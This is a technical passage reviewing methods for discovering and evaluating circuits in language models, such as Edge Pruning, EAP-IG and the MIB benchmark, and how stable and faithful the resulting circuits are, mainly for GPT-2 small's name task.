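Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence from the full model low, while a penalty pushes most of them towards zero. At the end, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them to one residual stream, which takes a lot of memory.

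Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on name-task prompts from 30 templates. Every circuit kept about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The divergence was measured on prompts not used in the search, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the gap. EAP is far faster than Edge Pruning when there are few prompts, but Edge Pruning's running time hardly grew with more prompts because the number of training steps stayed the same.

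Training the masks together can still remove backups, because the penalty is lower when one of two interchangeable edges is dropped. An earlier mask method that Conmy and colleagues tried on the OR model kept only one of the two heads.

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.9 million that evaluated expressions such as "not False and True" with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues could examine only a small region of this circuit by hand, so even a very sparse circuit can remain mostly unexplained.

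### Tracing attention from one run

ACC++, the method Franco and colleagues used to trace their 3,000 name-task prompts, needs neither patching nor contrast prompts. It starts from the components that contribute directly to the answer and asks why each head attends where it does:

1. Choose a head and two positions, such as head 9.9 attending from the final "to" to "Mary".
2. Split the residual stream at "to" into the outputs of all earlier components.
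3. Split each output again along the directions that the head's QK matrix reads, which gives one candidate signal for each pair of a component and a direction.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
5. Remove them from that head's calculation in that order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges.
6. Do the same for the stream at "Mary", then repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

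An earlier version of the method chose components and directions separately and used attention scores from before the softmax. Its graphs averaged 639 edges on the name task, compared with 154 for ACC++.

The test in step 5 shows that a signal affects where the head attends, but not whether it affects the answer. Franco and colleagues checked this separately by ablating some of the signals, and often found a measurable effect on the name task. Each graph describes a single prompt, so finding a circuit for the whole task requires combining many graphs.

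### The methods on a common benchmark

*MIB* compares search methods on four tasks and five models. The researchers trained one of the models to have a known circuit for the name task. GPT-2 small is tested only on the name task because it can't do the others. The main score is based on faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers. It measures how far faithfulness is from 1 at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and averages the distance over that range, so lower is better. For the known circuit, the benchmark measures how well a method ranks the true edges above the others, so higher is better.

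| Method | GPT-2 small, name task | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, name task | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG on whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG had the best average over all tasks and models. Patching each edge came first on GPT-2 small, but it did badly on Qwen and worse than random on the known circuit. It is so slow that the researchers used fewer prompts for it, which may partly explain its poor results. The table has no results for ACDC, Edge Pruning or ACC++. UGS (uniform gradient sampling) learns a mask in a different way from Edge Pruning.

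The near-tie on GPT-2 small is little evidence of how well the methods find small circuits. The score is an even average over the share of edges kept, so circuits with more than 20% of the edges make up 80% of it, and those with less than 2% make up only 2%. A method could fail at every size a person might hope to interpret and still score about 0.02. This helps explain why EAP nearly matches the best method here but does much worse in the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, who kept 3.4% of the edges and compared predictions over the whole vocabulary.

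The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and researchers competed on it in a shared task in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective strategies were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions. In 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues still cited EAP-IG as the best single method on average.

### How much the output varies

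The success of filtering suggests that a single search picks up a good deal of noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) as evidence that gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs and that the resulting circuit depends on the search settings.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined where this variation comes from. For each of three tasks, including the name and year tasks, they drew four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from the same collection. They ran EAP-IG on each set and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits by dividing the number of edges found in both by the number found in at least one.

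They attribute some of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages. It gives the slope at every step equal weight, although an activation may change a lot during one step and hardly at all during the next. Their own method, CEAP, weights each slope by the change that actually took place:

CEAP score = sum over steps of (slope at the step) · (change in the activation during the step)

The circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, on models that included GPT-2 small.

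Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with many edges shared within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, averaging over templates would blend several circuits into one.

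Circuits with low overlap can still reflect the same mechanism, however. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC 75 times on a copying task in five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The edges differed even between runs under the same conditions. But the circuits worked about equally well on each other's prompts, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest running the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. A researcher who finds two different circuits should also test each on the other's prompts before concluding that the model has two mechanisms.

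### Agents that explain the components

Language-model agents have begun to explain the components of a circuit, a step that these programs leave out. The agent that Haklay and colleagues tested in March 2026 received 20 prompts and a published list of components to explain, and did not search for edges.

The agent could use the logit lens, activation patching, attention patterns and a tool that numbers the tokens in a prompt. In each round, it analysed the latest results, wrote down three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. For one name-task head, it wrote the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to check whether the head's behaviour depended on an act of giving. It settled on a description after an average of 4.5 rounds. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged whether they matched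 the published ones.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls across all six circuits, but it did about as well as the same model working from a fixed set of results in a single pass. The freedom to design experiments therefore brought no consistent benefit. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so newer models might make better use of that freedom.

It is also hard to tell whether the agent's answers came from its experiments, because the model seems to have memorised some of the published findings. A model trained on text about the name circuit could label head 9.9 a name mover without running any experiments. The comparison also counts a correct description as a mistake if it differs from the published one.

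Newer models have probably been trained on more of this literature, which would make memorisation a bigger problem. Haklay and colleagues propose judging descriptions by whether components that supposedly do the same job can be swapped for one another inside the model. This test doesn't require a published answer.

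## Checking whether the circuit accounts for the behaviour

Any search, by hand or by software, returns some list of components, so researchers need a way to tell a good list from a bad one. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for comparing a circuit with the whole model, and most later tests either build on them or respond to their weaknesses.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

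Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the average when circuit C runs alone. K is a set of components taken from the circuit, and v is a single component. The three criteria use these quantities:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model. It is complete if the circuit and the model still perform similarly after any set K of the circuit's components is removed from both. It is minimal if, for every component v in the circuit, there is at least one set K of other circuit components such that, once K is removed, also removing v greatly changes the circuit's performance.

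Suppose a model contains two separate chains of heads, either of which is enough to produce a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only the first chain also scores 4, so it is perfectly faithful even though it misses half the mechanism. The completeness test reveals the omission by removing the first chain from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then scores 0, while the model still scores 4.

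A circuit containing both chains is faithful and complete, but so is the entire model, which is why the third criterion is needed. Removing one head from the first chain changes nothing while the second chain works. If the second chain has already been removed as K, removing that head lowers performance by the full 4 points, so the head belongs in the circuit. Removing a head with no role in the task would make no difference for any choice of K.

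The 26 heads of the name circuit score 0.46 below the model's 3.56, which is 87% of its performance. Testing completeness fully would require trying about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. In two of these, they removed ten random sets of heads and then each class of heads, such as all the name movers, and the circuit's score stayed close to the model's.

They also built sets one head at a time, at each step adding whichever of ten random candidates most increased the mismatch. (The pseudocode in their appendix doesn't match this description, because it picks the head that most changes the circuit's own score.) Removing the sets found by this greedy search left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's whole score. One set contains heads 10.7, 5.5, 2.2 and 4.11, which belong to three different classes. The researchers could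 not interpret these sets, so they know that the circuit is incomplete but not what is missing. The missing parts plausibly include unlisted backup heads, since Gong and colleagues later found heads outside the published list that help with the repair.

### A simpler circuit with a better score

Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the backups, the negative name movers and the three fuzzy heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But removing heads at random or by class easily showed that it was incomplete, because the model kept working when removing the same heads disabled the circuit.

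The smaller circuit probably scores well because the effects of its omissions cancel out. Removing the two negative name movers from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's, and leaving out heads that help the right answer lowers it again. Faithfulness alone would favour the smaller circuit, even though it lacks the negative heads and the backups, both of which affect the model's behaviour. The evidence for the larger circuit comes from the random and class-wise removals, since the greedy search found similarly large mismatches for both circuits.

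All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but some only narrowly. With a suitable K, removing head 0.1 changes the score by 1.30, while removing head 9.0 or 11.9 changes it by only 0.04, about 1% of the model's score. The test also measures only the size of the change, so a head can pass without helping the model do the task. For example, once heads 9.9 and 10.0 have been removed, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raises the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

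"Completeness" now often has a different meaning. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the following definitions, where F(∅) is the score with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(M without C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Apart from scaling, the new completeness measure is the old incompleteness measure with K set to the whole circuit. It would detect the missing second chain in the example above, but it tests only one of the many subsets the original criterion covers. It has no equivalent of the greedy search that revealed the name circuit's incompleteness.

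### How the score depends on the ablation

The 87% also depends on how the researchers removed the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. When they retested the name circuit, the score fell if they replaced outputs with those from single three-name prompts instead of averages, or if they ablated heads at every token position, including the positions where the circuit is supposed to use them. The score rose when they ablated individual edges, and the version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described had a median well above 100%.

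The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by averaging the percentages. Practice still varies, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers GPT-2 small and three newer models, averages the scores of individual prompt pairs.

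Miller and colleagues argue that no single correct ablation can settle these differences, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Their example is one of the tiny transformers on which ACDC had seemed to fail with contrast prompts. One edge in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit needs this edge if the ablation sets it to zero, which removes the position information, but not if the ablation replaces it with its value from a contrast prompt, which is identical. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit even though they were searching with contrast prompts. When the correct circuit was defined to match the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

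In the name task, activations averaged over three-name prompts still contain the information that a name should come next, so a circuit tested with them only has to determine which name. With zero ablation, it must also determine that the next word should be a name.

The effect can be large. For the same 26 heads, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured a faithfulness of 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.906 with optimal ablation and 0.644 with resampling. Their contrast prompts could differ in the place and object as well as the names, which may account for part of the drop. They also subtracted the score of an empty circuit, as in the formula above, so the 0.956 isn't directly comparable with the original 87%.

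Researchers also have to choose how faithful a circuit must be, and this choice can affect how circuits compare. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares name-task circuits in two models with GPT-2 small's architecture, one of them adversarially trained. At 85% faithfulness, a common cutoff, the two circuits were the same size, but at higher levels the model without adversarial training needed a much larger circuit.

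### Comparing a circuit with chance

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without a comparison to random circuits. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) provides one for a different task. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's score, while random heads from the same layers did about as badly as no heads. The final circuit of 189 heads outperformed the intact model, and that excess also counts as a faithfulness gap under the original formula.

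Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such comparisons into statistical tests. Three of these are strict:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the model on about half the prompts. The researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should reveal nothing about the full model's score on it.
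- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges. An edge fails only if there is significant evidence that its effect is too small to rank in the top tenth of these effects, so an edge with an uncertain result passes.

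The researchers applied these tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs compiled into tiny transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | fail | fail | pass |
| Name task, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Year task, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

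(The appendix contradicts the pass for Python documentation, reporting that fewer than half of that circuit's edges were significant.)

The name circuit scored higher than the model on 24% of prompts and the year circuit on 7%. Equivalence is an odd standard because it depends only on which of the two scores higher. A circuit would fail if it scored 0.001 lower on every prompt, but pass if it scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. The minimality result is easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges of the name circuit, and about half the edges of the simplified year circuit that Conmy and colleagues had used, without making either less faithful.

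Two more lenient tests compare the published circuits with random ones. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But a random selection of that size will often lack some edge that the task needs, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Removing either published circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. However, when the replacements came from contrast prompts, removing the circuit did more damage than replacing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

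### The worst prompts

Averages also hide differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the name circuit's scores could span 50 percentage points, and that a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, but the wide middle range suggests that the circuit errs in both directions and that these errors partly cancel out in the average.

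uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked at the worst cases directly. The high KL divergences they found for the name circuit came from pairing each prompt with any contrast prompt, even one with a different place and object. They argue that this is fair because the published explanation doesn't depend on either. They also repeated the test with matched pairs, which differ only in the names:

| Circuit | Average, any pair | Worst, any pair | Average, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs |
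|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Year task | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matching removes most of the average divergence, but the name circuit still fails badly on some ordinary prompts. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit scores "Jacob" much higher.

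The circuit matches the full model especially poorly when the object is romantic. Three of the dataset's eight objects, "kiss", "necklace" and "ring", account for eight of the ten worst matches the paper lists. All ten also use the same template, "had a lot of fun at the", so the object is probably not the only cause. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they did not identify those parts.

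### Reproducing the model's mistakes

The tests so far mostly use prompts that the model gets right. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) keeps only the name-task prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly. But a circuit is supposed to explain what the model does, including when it predicts the wrong name.

Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 test prompts and found 884 on which GPT-2 small preferred the repeated name. They ran several circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others, then recorded how often each circuit made the same choice as the model:

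| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 26 heads | mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
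| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| | resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With mean ablation, the published circuit gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts where the model gives the wrong one. It still agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, because the model is rarely wrong. A rule that always picks the name that isn't repeated would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts. High agreement on this task is therefore weak evidence that a circuit works the way the model does.

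A faithfulness score near 1 doesn't guarantee that a circuit reproduces the model's errors. Edge Pruning's circuit scored 1.002 with resampling but reproduced fewer than a fifth of them. The training goal doesn't explain this gap, because all three automated methods optimise for matching the model's full output distribution, not the correct answer.

The circuit may disagree with the model more often on errors because the model's two logits are close together there, so any small change could reverse the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each prompt the model got wrong with one it got right by a similar logit difference. With mean ablation, the published circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the correctly answered prompts and 14.8% of the errors. With resampling, the figures were 71.3% and 40.0%. Small logit differences therefore explain only part of the gap in agreement,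 and more of it with resampling than with mean ablation.

The rarity of errors during the search explains only part of why circuits reproduce a model's errors less reliably than its correct answers. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%. The gap also appeared where errors were common. Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search examples wrong on a set of multiple-choice science questions, and a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but 54.4% of its wrong ones.

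The gap does not appear on the Python documentation task, where an EAP-IG circuit with mean ablation matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. The comparison can't include the year task because GPT-2 small's top answer there is always right.

### What the 26 heads leave out

To find out what was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the published circuit. They considered all 144 heads at 25 kinds of position, which gave 3,574 possible additions. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising candidates, then tested those exactly. They rewarded agreement on errors and penalised both larger circuits and any drop of more than half a percentage point on correct prompts.

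The search added 63 nodes, each a head at one kind of position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the errors and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on the correct prompts. The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers.

In the first control, random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of errors, with a median of 29.3%, so adding almost any heads helps a little. The second control left the original circuit unchanged and raised the logit of the repeated name until agreement on correct prompts fell to the same 98.93%, which reproduced only 20.4% of errors. The selected heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong, and don't just push it towards the wrong name in general.

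The researchers then traced how the added heads produce the 137 recovered errors. For example, in one prompt Sara and Courtney visit a hospital, where Courtney gives someone a bone, and the model wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara" as the recipient. In one route to such errors, the added heads bring in information about the object, here "bone", which changes what the steering heads pass on from the second "Courtney". The name movers then attend more to the wrong name and copy it.

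To test this route, the researchers patched the changed part of the steering heads' output into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. That circuit then output the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. In another experiment, they kept the added heads' attention fixed but replaced what these heads read at the object's position with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated the replacement while holding the steering heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much, but not all, of the object's influence therefore passes through the steering heads.

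A second route runs through the right name's position, where heads 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.10 write and later MLP layers transform the result. This changes the keys that the name movers use to find the name, so ordinary name movers attend to it less and negative name movers attend to it more. Patching just these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the keys at other positions reproduced none. Wang and colleagues had not traced these keys.

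The object route might also help explain why the published circuit does badly on prompts about kisses and necklaces, since it omits a path by which the object affects the choice of name. This remains a guess. The model usually gets those prompts right, and Zhang and colleagues did not determine which property of an object matters.

Their account also leaves 56 of the 225 errors unexplained, because it covers only those that the extended circuit recovered. The search added no MLP layers because all of them were already active. The extension also more than triples the number of nodes. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had allowed. But the improvement carried over to resampling, where agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct prompts.

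Reproducing errors also doesn't prove that a circuit has the right mechanism. For a Qwen model answering science questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed correction to the logit of each answer letter. Agreement on errors rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and agreement on correct answers rose too, although the circuit was unchanged. They therefore treat matching the model's errors as a necessary but not sufficient test.

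### A checklist for reading a circuit paper

1. Find out what replaced the ablated parts and which prompts the replacements came from. Look for a second kind of ablation.
2. Check how the researchers calculated faithfulness, including what an empty circuit scores and whether they averaged before dividing. Treat a score well above 100% as a mismatch.
3. Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size, and with a simple rule that gives the right answers.
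4. See whether the researchers removed parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the model. A search for the worst removals is more informative than a few random ones.
5. Look at the spread of scores across prompts, and read the worst prompts for a shared object, name order or template.
6. Check whether the prompts include any that the model gets wrong. If they do, look for separate agreement figures for right and wrong answers, and for the number of errors behind them.
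7. Make sure that the final figures come from prompts the researchers didn't use to choose the circuit.

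## Whether the result holds for other prompts, training runs and models

Researchers usually test a finished circuit on prompts they held back from the search. But those prompts tend to share the original templates, and the test uses the same trained model. The result may still fail if researchers reword the prompts, repeat the search, retrain the model or study a different one.

### New wordings of the same task

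Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote seven variants of the name task. One adds a third person. Another replaces the names with labels, so Person X and Person Y go to the store and "Person X gave a drink to Person". For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit, about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from the other variants. The table shows five of the seven variants.

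| Circuit found on | Right name first | Repeated name first | Both orders | Extra sentence | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Repeated name first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Both orders | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Extra sentence | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Labels | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

They count a circuit as transferring to another variant if it scores about as well there as the circuit found on that variant, allowing for sampling noise. They compared only variants that differ in one respect, which left seven pairs for the name task in GPT-2 small. Six of these transferred in one direction, one in neither, and none in both. Across four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions, 86 in one, and 7 in neither.

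One-way transfer is weak evidence of a different mechanism. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, or that the two may partly overlap. The table suggests a third possibility, that the search sometimes finds a poor circuit. On prompts with an extra sentence, the circuit found on those same prompts scores 0.56, while the circuit found on prompts where the repeated name comes first scores 0.89.

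The pair that failed both ways was ordinary prompts in both name orders and prompts with labels. Their circuits had a Jaccard overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for circuits found on two halves of the same dataset. This is better evidence of a difference in mechanism, but name order may explain part of it. The repeated label comes first in the example above, and the circuit from ordinary prompts with the repeated name first scores 0.77 on labels, close to the 0.83 of the labels' own circuit.

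The extra-sentence prompts also test the published algorithm. One of them inserts "Mary was talking on the phone" into the usual Mary and John prompt. The three-step procedure would drop both names, as in Wang and colleagues' test that repeated the right name, yet GPT-2 small got 68.4% of these prompts right. A circuit found on ordinary prompts reached 0.89 on them, so the same connections seem to do something more general than the three-step description suggests. But that circuit has far more connections than the published one, so the result doesn't show that the published circuit's 26 heads would do as well.

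### One circuit for two mechanisms

A faithful circuit can also combine largely unrelated mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing name-task prompts with repeated sequences of names, which the model has to continue. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on the name task alone scored 0.63 on that task and 0.24 on the sequences. The circuit found on the sequences alone scored 0.60 on them and −0.47 on the name task. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.63 on both.

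Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 27% were in both the name-task and sequence circuits, 39% were only in the name-task circuit, 32% were only in the sequence circuit and 2% were in neither. The search could select about 1,600 edges, which was enough to include much of each circuit. A researcher who believed that the dataset contained a single task could not have discovered the mistake from the faithfulness scores.

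To address this, they score every edge on every prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and then find a separate circuit for each group. On a mixture of several variants of these two tasks, the method produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs that had shown no transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from randomly chosen groups, so the method works best when the differences between variants are large.

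Franco and colleagues traced circuits prompt by prompt and found that the circuits for the same task can group differently in different models. The circuits in GPT-2 small form two families based on name order, while those in Pythia-160M form many smaller families based on wording. A researcher who varied only the name order would therefore find the main division in GPT-2 small but miss the one in Pythia-160M.

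They also traced the name task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals passing between them partly depended on the language, a difference that a list of shared heads would have missed. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for languages with more similar syntax tended to be more alike (a correlation of 0.83), although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

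### Repeating the search

Circuits can also differ when the model does the same thing. In the 75 searches that Bayat Makou and colleagues ran on the copying task, pairs of circuits found in Pythia-1.4b using words of similar frequency had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs found using words of different frequencies. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search rather than from changing word frequency.

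Some edges appeared only in circuits for one range of word frequency. To test whether these edges specialise in such words, the researchers added those from one range to the edges common to all the conditions. Across the five models, the accuracy gain on other ranges was 81% to 97% of the gain on the range where the edges were found. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but work almost equally well on every range.

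A control experiment makes it less likely that the tests missed a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt, and used ablation to confirm that the two rules relied on different components. Their procedure detected this difference in both the edges and the transfer scores. However, in the main experiment they treated every token position alike and didn't examine the inside of components, so they could have missed specialisation at particular positions or within components.

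The researchers also found that the usual way of scoring a circuit can hide missing connections. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a circuit's components, including edges that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all conditions gave only about 12% accuracy on their own. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components raised this by 85 percentage points, to about 97%. This large increase applies to these shared edges, not to the full circuits. A whole-component score is evidence of which components matter, but it provides little evidence that the listed connections are sufficient.

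One-way transfer also appeared here. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Rai and colleagues kept circuit size fixed, so size can't explain their one-way results, but both studies show why a failure to transfer in one direction shouldn't be taken to mean there is a second mechanism.

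More than one explanation can get a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues (2025), as described by Bayat Makou and colleagues, trained small networks on Boolean functions and checked every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that causally matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Nobody can run this exhaustive check on GPT-2 small, but the result means that passing the usual tests doesn't rule out another explanation that would also pass them.

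### Training the model again

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, asked how many attention heads carry the answer to the name task, and whether the number stays the same when someone trains the model again. They use pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name, so each prompt has a different right answer. For a given set of heads, the test is:

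1. Run the model on both prompts and store the heads' outputs at the last token of the second one.
2. Run the first prompt again, replacing those heads' outputs at the last token with the stored ones.
3. Count a success if the model now prefers the second prompt's answer.

A set of heads is sufficient if it succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set has three heads. The researchers checked every single head and all 10,296 pairs, and none was sufficient. They also tested five models with the same architecture that others had trained from different random seeds. In each one, exactly one pair of heads is sufficient. All six models get between 98.9% and 99.8% of prompts right, so the difference can't be seen from their accuracy.

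The five newer models share a training recipe that differs from OpenAI's, so the change from three heads to two may come from the recipe rather than chance. Ten training runs of Pythia-160M give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the random seed. One head is sufficient in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair is sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set the search found has five heads. The best single head succeeds on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

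The number can also change during training without much effect on accuracy. In the Pythia run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set they found changed size twelve times across the checkpoints they examined.

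Some of these changes may look larger than they are because the count depends on a cutoff. If a head's success rate falls from 90.1% to 89.9%, the number of heads needed can rise from one to two even though the model has barely changed. The cutoff can't explain the fall from 93% to 29%.

### Why three heads and 26 heads are both right

The three heads that He and colleagues found in GPT-2 small don't replace the 26 that Wang and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads the model needs to work out the answer, and ablated everything else, while He and colleagues left the rest of the model running and looked for heads whose outputs at the last token are enough to change the answer.

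Nine of the 26 heads write at earlier positions, so a count of heads at the last token excludes them. But the three heads' stored outputs already include their effect, because the model processed the whole second prompt before those outputs were copied. The stored activation of the neuron that restores "Prize" after "Nobel Peace" likewise reflects earlier computation.

Wang and colleagues had come close to this result when they swapped the outputs of the four steering heads. The swap reversed the answer on average, although those four heads do not perform the task alone.

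### How many prompts a claim needs

Researchers usually check whether a set of heads is sufficient by measuring its success rate on a batch of prompts and seeing whether it exceeds a cutoff. This check is unreliable when the true rate is close to the cutoff. If the true rate is 89.5% and the cutoff is 90%, the standard error on 100 prompts is about 3 percentage points, and the measured rate will exceed 90% about 39% of the time.

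He and colleagues found almost the same figure in their six models with GPT-2 small's architecture. When the best set fell half a percentage point short of the cutoff, using 100 prompts led to a set being wrongly judged sufficient 38% of the time, and using 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. In the Pythia runs, the error rate with 100 prompts was also 38%, but for claims that missed the cutoff by up to two points.

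They propose a certificate, a rule for sampling prompt pairs until the evidence for a claim is strong enough. For each candidate set, the rule measures how much better the results fit success rates above the cutoff than the best-fitting rate at or below it. It averages this evidence over the candidates and accepts the claim once the average reaches 20. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5%, even though the researcher checks the results after every few prompts.

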